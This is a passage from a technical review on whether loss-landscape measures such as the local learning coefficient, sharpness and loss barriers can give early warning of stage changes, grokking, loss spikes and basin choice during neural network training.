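The theory does not predict that the LLC moves first in either case. The loss and the LLC are both properties of the region where the probability is concentrated, so they change together when the probability moves to another region. Calculating the tipping point in advance would require knowing the loss and the LLC of the solution that will replace the current one, but measurements at the current weights describe only the current solution.

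Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian learning in ways that affect when a network switches solutions. The network has only one set of weights at a time and has to move from one solution to the next. Also, $n$ counts examples, not training steps, so it stays constant in grokking, where the training set is fixed. The basin-selection paper therefore uses the LLC to determine which solution is preferable and treats the timing of the switch as dependent on the optimiser.

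Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked whether transitions during gradient descent have Bayesian counterparts. They used small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. In one set, every transition they observed led to a lower loss and a higher LLC, as the trade-off requires. But where the calculated tipping point fell at a small $n$, slight changes in the LLC or in the terms the formula omits could make the Bayesian transition disappear, so the team could not be sure that one existed.

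A forecast would also need a law for how long gradient descent takes to switch. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested an Arrhenius-style law, borrowed from chemistry, on a network that groks and on a toy autoencoder. Across the paper's experiments, some results matched known scaling laws and others departed from theory.

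### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues looked for such transitions in two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. Each input listed example pairs of $x$ and $y$ that followed a new hidden linear rule, and the model had to work out the rule from the pairs and predict the next $y$.

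They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve with a Gaussian process, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked the steps where the slope was zero. Where the curve flattened without changing direction, they marked the flattest point if its slope was below a small threshold. They then searched each stage for changes in behaviour and internal structure.

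| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions; learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token start to form; the LLC falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; the model learns from context |
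| Language | after 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns from context |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights go to zero; the LLC falls |
| Regression | after 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the paper's example, the language model becomes better at completing the surname "Dursley" once the name has appeared in the passage.

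The paper's discussion says that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour. The paper doesn't claim that the stages came first, and it leaves any causal connection to future work. One version's title says that degeneracy drives stagewise development, which suggests a stronger claim, but the journal version's title joins the two with "and".

Even the match in timing is looser than the table may suggest. The stages cover the whole run, so every change has to fall within one of them, and the longest lasts 194,000 steps. The team also looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries. The most convincing match is at the boundary that ends the first stage, at about step 900. Removing the position information made almost no difference to the language model before then, and made its predictions worse afterwards. Repeating the comparison with boundaries placed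 at random would show how often matches this close arise by chance.

The little evidence on whether the LLC changes before the model does is mixed. The regression model came closest to ignoring the context slightly after the first boundary, so the LLC changed direction first in that case. But the same model's embeddings began to collapse into fewer directions near the end of the second stage, before the LLC started to fall. In the language model, the heads that would form the induction circuit began to connect with each other during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This looks like a real early sign, but the team found it by comparing the heads' weight matrices, which requires knowing which heads to compare.

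The stages were reproducible across five seeds of each model. All five language models went through the first four stages, and the regression models hardly differed from one another. But the paper shows only the loss and the LLC for the additional runs, so a forecaster can't use them to check whether a model whose LLC changed direction late also learned late.

Some measurements that take less compute than the LLC also detect stage boundaries. In the regression model, the first two boundaries are clearly visible in the loss. The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries, which the team counts in favour of the LLC. The comparison is less clear for timing, because curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until about step 40,000. Curvature might therefore have been the more useful early sign of the third stage, although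 a single run is not enough to establish whether its earlier turn was related to what followed.

The long falls in the LLC are hard for the theory to explain, because its standard example is a move to a more complex solution, in which the LLC rises. The team suggests that the regression model's outputs stop depending on many weights once its normalisation weights reach zero, which would lower the LLC, but calls a full explanation an open problem. Billa's results on small networks are consistent with the cautious reading of the order of events, since the LLC did not change before behaviour in any of the 24 cases.

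### A peak before grokking

The basin-selection paper follows the LLC through grokking in two-layer networks that learn addition modulo $p$. The hidden units square their input, which makes the mathematics simple enough to derive the LLC exactly. Each unit has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. Doubling the input weights and dividing the output weights by four leaves the function unchanged, so only $3p-1$ directions per unit make a difference. With $K$ hidden units, the generalising solution should have

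$$\lambda=\tfrac12 K(3p-1),$$

which is 80,896 for the main experiment, where $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$. Across networks of different sizes, the measured LLC at the end of training grew linearly with both $p$ and $K$, as the formula predicts.

The corresponding formula for the memorising solution holds the input weights fixed and counts only the output weights, so the two formulas' values are not comparable. It gives at most $pK/2$, or 27,136, which would otherwise make memorising the simpler solution. The paper also notes that a trained network may effectively use fewer than $K$ distinct units, which would lower its LLC. The evidence that grokking lowers the LLC therefore comes from the measured curves.

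Those curves are averages over 100 seeds. Training accuracy reaches its ceiling almost at once. The LLC rises to a peak and then declines, and validation accuracy climbs sharply. The team computes the LLC from training data alone, yet its curve closely mirrors the validation loss, and they conclude that it tracks the onset of generalisation. They do not claim that it predicts the onset. However, the LLC and the trace of the Hessian both peak before the generalisation transition, so either might give early warning of it, though nobody has yet tested this.

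The LLC's early peak may come before generalisation only because of how the two events are dated. A peak marks the start of a decline, whereas researchers usually date generalisation by the middle or end of a rise. Averages over seeds can also hide the order of events within single runs. The team's published files include LLC and accuracy values throughout training, which could be used to test whether networks whose LLC peaks early also generalise early.

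The team compared different learning rates and found that higher rates went with a lower LLC peak and a smaller average gap between training and validation accuracy. As with Xu's scaling law, the experimenter chose the learning rate, which may simply affect both the peak and the gap. The team calls the connection interpretive.

After both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC kept falling and the trace of the Hessian began to rise. The team suggests that weight decay was still simplifying the network without changing its answers. A monitor that treated every large change in these measures as a warning would raise a false alarm here.

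### Circuits in a model with a billion weights

Researchers can usually tell what has changed inside a small network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* attempts this in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, on the task of closing nested brackets. The researchers identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLPs (the layers between the attention layers) by removing components and observing the effect on the model's predictions. They then asked whether the local geometry changes along with how these components work together.

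For each pair of components, they scaled both outputs up and down by up to 5 per cent. They measured the part of the joint response that no combination of the two separate responses could reproduce, and called it the interaction curvature. They also removed the components completely, separately and together, and measured the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. They took both measurements for 43 pairs from the circuit and 43 comparison pairs, at 148 checkpoints and on four batches of bracket strings. The table gives the range of median correlations across the batches.

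| Measure of the model's response | Pairs | Controls | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one | Circuit | None | 0.36–0.45 |
| Change in the whole prediction | Circuit | None | 0.44–0.56 |
| Change in the whole prediction | Circuit | Ordinary curvature, loss and step | 0.14–0.18 |
| Change in the whole prediction | Comparison | Ordinary curvature, loss and step | 0.04–0.06 |
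| Same, between neighbouring checkpoints | Circuit | Changes in the same three | 0.07–0.10 |

The correlations of 0.36 to 0.45 include any correlation that arises only because both series change over the course of training. With the controls, the correlation for the whole prediction falls to about a third, and between neighbouring checkpoints it is smaller still. Block-bootstrap intervals for the controlled results on circuit pairs stay above zero, so there is probably a weak association in this training run. However, all four batches of input were used on the same run, so the intervals do not measure how the result would vary with another seed.

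Each of these correlations compares the geometry at a checkpoint with the effect of removing components at the same checkpoint, so none of them shows which change came first. The uncontrolled correlations would be the same if the 148 checkpoints were shuffled into any order. Testing whether one change leads the other would require correlating measurements from different checkpoints.

Such a test might not find much, because scaling a component's output slightly and removing it entirely are the same intervention at two sizes. For single components, the curvature of the small intervention and the effect of the large one have a median partial correlation of 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints. The curvature is therefore a convenient substitute for removing components, but a measurement so close to its target will tend to change at the same time as the target rather than before it.

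The LLC may also miss part of how a circuit develops. The researchers counted how many directions in a component's weights the data constrain, which is roughly what the LLC measures when the loss is quadratic. For the 118 components outside the circuit, changes in this count followed changes in the effect of removing the component fairly well (0.47). For the 26 components inside it, changes in the count hardly followed changes in that effect (0.09), while changes in total curvature followed them much better (0.56). The researchers suggest that a circuit component grows stronger along directions the data already constrain, which raises the curvature but not the count. If so, an ability could strengthen considerably while the LLC stayed flat.

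### How the sampler can blur or move a transition

The estimator's settings affect the height of an LLC curve and can also change its shape, which can shift when a transition appears to happen. The main difficulty is choosing how strongly to pull the samples back towards the checkpoint.

The LLC estimate can fall as a checkpoint gets further from a minimum, even if the landscape is equally degenerate. For example, a single weight $u$ with loss $\tfrac12(u-b)^2$ has a true LLC of 0.5 at its minimum, and a checkpoint at $u=0$ is a distance $b$ from that minimum. With the basin-selection paper's settings of $n\beta=30$ and a pull of $\gamma=5$, a formula in the billion-parameter study gives an expected estimate of 0.43 when $b=0$, 0.28 when $b=0.1$ and −0.89 when $b=0.3$. A network is likely to be further from a minimum while it is learning something quickly, so the estimate could dip during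 a transition and recover afterwards. The dip would look like a brief simplification of the model.

A stronger pull reduces this error but makes the estimate depend on curvature. With $\gamma=1{,}000$ and the checkpoint exactly at the minimum, the estimate is 0.015 if the curvature is 1 and 0.12 if the curvature is 10, though the true LLC is 0.5 in both cases. At that setting the estimate mostly measures curvature, so if it changed before the model's behaviour did, the early change would really be in curvature rather than the LLC.

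With standard settings, the samples for the model with a billion weights typically ended up three to seven times as far from the checkpoint as the normal size of a weight. None of the chains stayed where the model's predictions were preserved, and nearly all the estimates were negative. Setting $\gamma$ to about 700,000 pulled the samples toward the checkpoint strongly enough to keep them there, but this pull overwhelmed the loss, so the samples reflected only the pull. There may be no good setting between these two, so the researchers set an explicit limit on how far their samples could change the predictions.

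Estimates can still form a convincing curve when the samples wander this far. In an earlier sweep with a very weak pull, the estimates had a median correlation of 0.75 with how well a linear probe could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the network's activations. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.05.

Step size causes related problems. If it is too large, the chain diverges, as happened in some of Lau and colleagues' runs. If it is too small, the chain ends before the loss has settled. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. This seems a sensible minimum check, but they applied it to only a few runs and checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end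 of training can fail earlier, when the landscape is more complex. If chains settle faster at some checkpoints than at others, the LLC curve will partly reflect how quickly the sampler settles.

In the billion-parameter study's sweep, the loss was still rising during the last 60 samples in about 90 per cent of cases. Averaging only those samples, instead of the whole chain, nearly doubled the typical estimate but hardly changed the ranking of components within a checkpoint. This suggests that these rankings are more reliable than the sizes of the estimates.

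Hoogland and colleagues reused the same random numbers at every checkpoint to reduce sampling noise. This gives a smoother curve, but one still has to recompute the whole curve with other random numbers to see how far its turning points move. They acknowledge that their stage boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for a plateau. Plotting the logarithm of training time instead of training time itself can also shift the flattest point of a curve that slows down without reversing, though it doesn't move a true peak.

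The size of the neighbourhood could determine whether the LLC changes before behaviour does. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the LLC requires a choice of scale, because the coefficient of an area is the smallest one found at any point in it. A wide neighbourhood might include a simpler solution before the network's weights reach it, so the LLC would fall early. With a narrow neighbourhood, it would fall only once the weights got there. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to hope that the LLC can give a warning, but it also means that a researcher could widen the neighbourhood until an early change appeared.

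## Sharpness and unstable training

The theory behind the LLC gives little reason to expect the geometry to change before behaviour does, but there is a clear reason to expect this before a sudden rise in the training loss. When the landscape curves too steeply for the size of the training steps, the weights start to jump back and forth across a valley, and the jumps take time to grow large enough to affect the loss.

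### The stability limit

Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12\lambda e^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and $e$ is the error, or distance from the minimum. The gradient is $\lambda e$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$e_{\text{new}} = e-\eta\lambda e=(1-\eta\lambda)\,e.$$

Every step multiplies the error by the same factor, so the error shrinks if that factor is between −1 and 1. When $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor is below −1, so the error changes sign at each step and grows.

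With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 20. If the curvature is 19, the factor is −0.9 and the error falls to 7 per cent of its original size in 25 steps. If the curvature is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the error grows about elevenfold in 25 steps. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it grows about 117-fold.

The further the curvature exceeds the limit, the shorter the warning. When the curvature is 1 per cent above the limit, the error grows by 2 per cent per step and takes about 230 steps to grow a hundredfold. At 10 per cent above, it takes 25 steps.

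The two-weight network that illustrated rescaling, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, can also produce a loss spike. Its minima lie along a curved valley, where the sharpness is $a^2+b^2$. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) starts such a network on a steep part of the valley with a learning rate of 0.95, for which the sharpness limit is 2.11. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the sharpness is 2.01. Rescaling also changes which learning rates are stable, so the sensitivity of sharpness to rescaling is not a drawback here.

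### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks reach this limit through training alone. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole training set. Sharpness tended to rise while it was below $2/\eta$, a pattern they named progressive sharpening. It then stayed at or just above this limit, a regime they called the edge of stability. In this regime, the loss fluctuated from step to step but declined over longer periods.

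In one small image classifier, the learning rate was 0.01 and the sharpness limit was 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, the weights oscillated more and more widely along the steepest direction, but the loss kept falling. It spiked about 215 steps after the crossing. The growing oscillations explain why the loss spiked only after the sharpness had crossed the limit.

However, sharpness crossing the limit is useful as a warning only once, because sharpness then stays near the limit for the rest of the run, even though the loss mostly improves. Avoiding the crossing is rarely practical. For a standard image network, the team calculated that training with a learning rate low enough to stay below the limit would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at an ordinary learning rate.

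On a true quadratic, the oscillations would grow forever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why they usually do not in a neural network. Let $x$ be the displacement along the steepest direction and $y$ the amount by which sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form, their equations are

$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta_s x_t^2\right).$$

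Here $\alpha$ is the rate of progressive sharpening and $\beta_s$ measures how strongly sharpness varies with the weights. While $x$ is small, sharpness rises. Once $y$ is positive, $x$ grows, and when $x$ is large enough, sharpness falls again, as the second equation shows. The oscillations then shrink and the cycle starts again.

The equations resemble those for predators and prey, and they make it hard to test which series leads. In small cycles, sharpness peaks a quarter of a cycle before the oscillations do, and the oscillations peak a quarter of a cycle before sharpness reaches its lowest point. A cross-correlation function would therefore have a positive peak with sharpness leading and a negative peak of equal size with the oscillations leading, so a search for the largest absolute value could pick either.

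### Momentum, Adam and small batches

Most large models are trained with methods whose stability limits differ from those of plain full-batch gradient descent. Momentum carries over a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Stability under Adam therefore depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after it has been divided by those averages.

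The table gives the level at which curvature settles, with values for $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$.

| Method | Relevant curvature | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | Sharpness | $2/\eta$ | 20 |
| Full batch, ordinary momentum | Sharpness | $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ | 38 |
| Full batch, Nesterov momentum | Sharpness | $2(1+\beta)/[\eta(1+2\beta)]$ | 13.6 |
| Full batch, Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | $2(1+\beta)/[\eta(1-\beta)]$ | 380 |
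| Small batches | Batch sharpness | $2/\eta$ | 20 |
| Small batches, momentum | Batch sharpness | $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ | 2 |

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports that under Adam, the preconditioned sharpness levelled off while the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. When training became unstable at a low learning rate, the gradients grew, Adam shortened its steps in response, and the weights continued into sharper regions. At a higher learning rate, the weights instead jumped to a flatter region. Ordinary sharpness can therefore rise or fall after the same kind of instability.

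Batch sharpness measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that it settles at $2/\eta$ in small-batch training, while the sharpness of the full loss is generally lower. The difference can be small. In an experiment with a limit of 200 and batches of 100, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a batch sharpness of about 183 and a full-batch sharpness of about 200, which is closer to the limit.

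Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that adding momentum allows more curvature when batches are large and less when they are small. They also restarted image classifiers from saved checkpoints with a higher learning rate or a smaller batch. The loss spiked when the change put batch sharpness above the level the new settings allow. This is good evidence that curvature limits stable training, but the experimenters caused these spikes, so the tests don't show how well curvature predicts spikes in an undisturbed run.

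The optimiser also affects whether sharpness is measured along the same direction from one checkpoint to the next. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) tracked the leading Hessian eigenvectors in small networks that classify images of digits and clothing, using five seeds. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the direction of highest curvature gradually stabilised. Under Adam, it kept changing until it differed from its earlier direction almost as much as the highest-curvature directions of two untrained networks differ from each other. The result for SAM, which steers training towards flatter regions, was in between.

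By the team's measure, about ten of roughly 100,000 weights also accounted for most of the steepest direction under Adam. Two sharpness values from distant checkpoints may therefore describe the curvature of different small parts of the network, and a smooth curve drawn through them would hide the change. Some of the movement may be less dramatic than it looks, because two directions with similar curvature can swap places as the steepest. The direction is also much steadier over short intervals. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that it barely changed from one step to the next in a small network trained with Adam.

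### Critical sharpness in language models

Kalra and colleagues track curvature in large language models using critical sharpness, their less compute-intensive substitute for sharpness. If the loss is roughly quadratic, critical sharpness under gradient descent is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the squared gradient along its eigenvector. For example, if 10 per cent of the squared gradient lies along a direction with curvature 100 and the rest along directions with curvature 1, critical sharpness is 10.9, while sharpness is 100.

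This average can miss early signs of instability. In small image classifiers trained on full batches, sharpness rose gradually to the limit, whereas critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. Critical sharpness above $2/\eta$ means, by definition, that the next step will raise the loss on the batch used to measure it. The crossing therefore gives only one step of warning, and any earlier warning has to come from the trend before it.

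In GPT-style transformers trained with Adam, critical sharpness tracked preconditioned sharpness throughout training. Both fell while the learning rate warmed up, levelled off while it was constant, and rose as it decayed. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness dropped quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training, including a final stage on more specialised text. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale, but the learning rate was falling for nearly all of that time, which raises the stability limit and lets sharpness increase.

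### Forecasting loss spikes

Large training runs often have loss spikes, in which the loss jumps and usually recovers. Bai and colleagues argue that Adam can cause them without any change in the landscape. As gradients shrink, Adam's running average of their size shrinks too, so its steps become larger relative to the gradient. When the gradients start to grow again, the average responds too slowly and the steps remain too large. They produced spikes this way on the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose curvature is always 1, so a monitor of ordinary sharpness would have shown no change.

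They propose a different predictor, the preconditioned curvature along the gradient. In a small network with seven spikes, the largest preconditioned eigenvalue exceeded its limit at ten time steps, and spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit too. In another network, the largest eigenvalue crossed at epoch 179, and the spike began at epoch 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

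The new predictor is more accurate, but it gives less warning. For plain gradient descent, the change in loss from one step is approximately

$$-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g^\top Hg,$$

which is positive exactly when the curvature along the gradient exceeds $2/\eta$. The test therefore detects that the coming step will raise the loss. The largest eigenvalue crosses earlier and also raises alarms that no spike follows.

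In a transformer with about 10 million weights, random variation between batches made the predictor noisy. The team replaced each value with the lowest from the previous, current and next steps, and the filtered predictor matched all seven spikes. But this version needs the next step's value, so it could not have given a warning at the time. They also tested a language model with 187 million weights and showed the curvature crossing the limit around one representative spike. Lowering $\beta_2$, the setting that controls how long Adam remembers old gradients, made spikes less frequent. This supports their explanation of the cause, but judging the predictor as a forecast would also require counting false alarms over the whole run.

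Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation...*, provide such a count for small transformers learning modular addition. They chose alarm thresholds on one set of runs and tested them on other runs, which contained 23 spikes. A warning counted if it came within the 500 updates before a spike.

| Signal | Spikes caught | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
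|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss curve | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Lowest recent gradient norm | 22 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Highest recent update norm | 15 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Highest attention score before normalisation | 4 of 23 | 1.70 |

These warnings come much earlier than those from the curvature along the gradient. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem, though, because spikes are also rare. The 16 test runs had at most 8,000 updates each, so 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates means up to 31 false alarms for 23 spikes. The success of the lowest recent loss as a predictor fits Bai and colleagues' explanation, since a very low loss usually means small gradients and a shrinking average in Adam. The study did not test any Hessian measure, but one would have to predict spikes better than the loss curve, which takes no extra computation to record.

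The evidence from a much larger model is less encouraging. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a family of language models, the largest with 375 billion weights. Its developers tested whether the gradient norm, the length of the gradient, predicted when a spike would begin, after controlling for recent spikes and restarts. Only increases in the last ten steps before a spike clearly predicted it. In those steps, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps beforehand did not measurably improve the prediction. The developers suspect that the late rise may be part of the spike itself.

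Even a strong signal of this kind would rarely justify stopping the run. The final version of the first phase contains 83 spikes in 210,000 steps, or about one in every 2,500. An increase of two standard deviations in the signal multiplies the odds by about 3.6, which raises the chance of a spike starting at the next step to roughly 1 in 700.

One episode suggests that a better measure may give earlier warning. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers repeatedly resumed training from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. After they went back to step 196,000 and trained forward again, the run passed this point safely, as did four later restarts from the new checkpoint at step 199,500. If all these attempts used the same batches, something in the old checkpoint's weights or optimiser state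 already made a spike likely about 40 steps before it happened. Comparing the curvature at the old and new checkpoints would be a good test, but nobody has reported it. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that whether spikes in large runs are crossings of the stability limit is still an open question.

### From training loss to behaviour

A spike in training loss need not affect what the finished model can do. In the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run, 69 per cent of the spikes occurred on stretches of training that the developers later discarded, so those stretches did not contribute to the final weights. Half of the remaining spikes lasted four steps or fewer. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on another large language model, reports that brief spikes have minimal effect on performance, while long ones can push test scores close to random guessing. Forecasting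 how long a spike will last would therefore be more useful for predicting behaviour than forecasting whether one will occur.

The learning-rate schedule can also change sharpness and loss at the same time. When Cohen and colleagues (2021) cut the learning rate of a network at the edge of stability, its sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new limit. A cut usually lowers the loss as well, because smaller steps reduce the oscillations. Sharpness can therefore rise as performance improves, even though the schedule caused both changes. Multiplying sharpness by the learning rate helps remove this effect. At the edge of stability under plain gradient descent, the product stays near 2 whatever the schedule, so a departure from 2 is more informative than a change in sharpness alone.

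The timing of spikes seems to depend on the learning-rate schedule too. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model whose learning rate decayed throughout training, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40 per cent of the run. In *K2-Horizon*, 91 per cent of spikes came that early in the one model with a decaying rate, compared with 43 to 67 per cent in the runs with a constant rate. That model was also the smallest, so its size may explain some of the difference. Even so, a forecast based only on the schedule would probably do better than chance, and a curvature measure should have to improve on that forecast.

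Kalra and colleagues come closest to forecasting behaviour from curvature. Starting from the OLMo-2 7B checkpoint, they computed, but did not apply, a training update for each of several mixtures of mathematics and the original web text. They then measured how large a step the model could take before its loss on various tasks rose. The mixture that allowed the largest step for all tasks together had about 70 per cent web text. When they trained the model on different mixtures at several learning rates, about 60 per cent web text gave the best balance between improving at school mathematics and keeping its score on a general knowledge test.

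This is a useful prediction of test scores from measurements made before the training, although it comes from a single starting checkpoint. It compares possible training plans but does not indicate when in a run the mathematics score will rise or the general knowledge score will fall.

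## Early choice of basin and the final model

Sharpness and the LLC describe the loss landscape close to the current weights. On a larger scale, loss barriers can show which low-loss region, or basin, a network is heading for. If training settles on a basin early, and networks in different basins behave differently, researchers could learn something about the finished model long before training ends. Connectivity would be a warning sign only if changes in it also came before changes in behaviour, and there is much less evidence of this.

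### Copying a network partway through training

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, often called a spawning experiment. Researchers train a network to step $k$, make two copies, and train both to the end on the same data in different random orders. They then measure the barrier between the two finished networks. A high barrier means the network had not yet settled into a basin at step $k$, because the order of the later data could still send the copies to different basins.

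The team used image classifiers, so the copies were also trained on different random crops and flips of the images. They measured the rise in classification error rather than in loss, averaged it over nine pairs of runs, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

| Network | Images | Copies share a basin from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | the start | 0% |
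| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

The table uses errors on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 did not settle within the range the team tested.

The barrier has to vanish eventually, since copies made at the last step are identical. Later copies also have fewer steps in which to drift apart, which alone could explain the trend. To check, the team trained every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps after it was made, and the results hardly changed.

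Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found similar timing in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. For ResNet-20, the barrier fell close to zero when they copied the network after two to five epochs (Frankle and colleagues' 2,000 steps are about five epochs). Across all the networks they tested, training settled on a basin between 1 and 10 per cent of the way through.

The choice of basin did not fully determine what the network learned. Copies in the same basin still classified some test images differently, but the later they had separated, the fewer these differences were. The team also replaced partly trained networks with linear approximations, which can no longer learn new features, and continued training. An approximation made after three or four epochs had about a third of the error of one made at the start, but only those made after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched the fully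 trained network.

Frankle and colleagues found one outcome associated with the barrier, the final accuracy of pruned networks. They removed most of the weights from trained networks, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and trained again. In five of nine settings, the pruned network came within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's accuracy, and its copies ended in the same basin. In the other four, it fell 2.4 to 3.2 points short, and its copies ended in different basins. However, the researchers measured the barrier only after training the copies to the end.

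### Tiny changes to the weights

Training two copies of a network on different data orders disturbs them throughout the rest of training, so comparing them does not show when the network is most sensitive to a disturbance. In 2025, two teams isolated the effect of timing by training both copies on identical batches and changing one copy's weights at a single step.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and applied a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$. In VGG-16, a perturbation before about step 2,500 led to a large barrier between the copies and many disagreements on test images. The same perturbation had far less effect after that step. The turning point for ResNet-20 came between steps 100 and 500. In both networks, the turning point roughly coincided with when the network's response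 to small weight changes began to change more slowly. The team limits its conclusions to image classification and offers no full theory.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that changing a single weight of ResNet-20 at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change made 0.5 per cent of the way through training had much less effect. The learning rate was still rising at that point, so a falling learning rate cannot explain why training had become more stable.

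These experiments support the idea of a sensitive early phase, but they differ on when it ends. Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16 settled before ResNet-20, whereas Zhou and colleagues' turning points come in the opposite order, although both teams used the same images and nearly the same learning-rate schedule. The most likely reason is that the end of the phase depends on the size and kind of perturbation. Kwok and colleagues found that the perturbation needed to produce a barrier kept growing during training, and that a very large one could still produce a barrier halfway through.

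In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, longer warm-up, larger batches, and wider, shallower networks made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. A difference in settling time between two runs with different settings may therefore be weak evidence about what the networks are learning.

### Equal accuracy, different strategies

The early choice of basin would matter most if networks in different basins solved the same task in different ways. The best evidence for this comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022). *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* studied 100 copies of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer.

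The team measured the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of models and grouped the models by these values. This gave a large cluster and a small one with 12 models. Average accuracy on ordinary test sentences was almost the same, at 84.4 per cent in the large cluster and 83.9 per cent in the small one.

The clusters differed much more on sentence pairs designed to detect whether a model takes the shortcut of only checking for shared words. A model that does this will wrongly say that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". Models in the large cluster got 30 per cent of such pairs right on average, and those in the small cluster got 10 per cent. Models in the small cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The large cluster also did worse than guessing, so its models relied heavily on the shortcut too.

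The other two tasks give weaker support. In the duplicate-question task, the clusters scored 0.436 and 0.424 on the difficult examples. The gap was even larger on ordinary examples, relative to the variation within clusters, so the clusters may partly reflect general quality. In the grammar task, only one of the 48 models was separate from the others, and it did better than they did on unfamiliar sentences.

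This also depends only partly on the loss landscape. Grouping models by the distance between their weights worked about as well as grouping them by barriers, and computing that distance doesn't require the loss. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer, had barriers of similar size and no clear clusters. Sharpness was a poor predictor of which strategy a model used.

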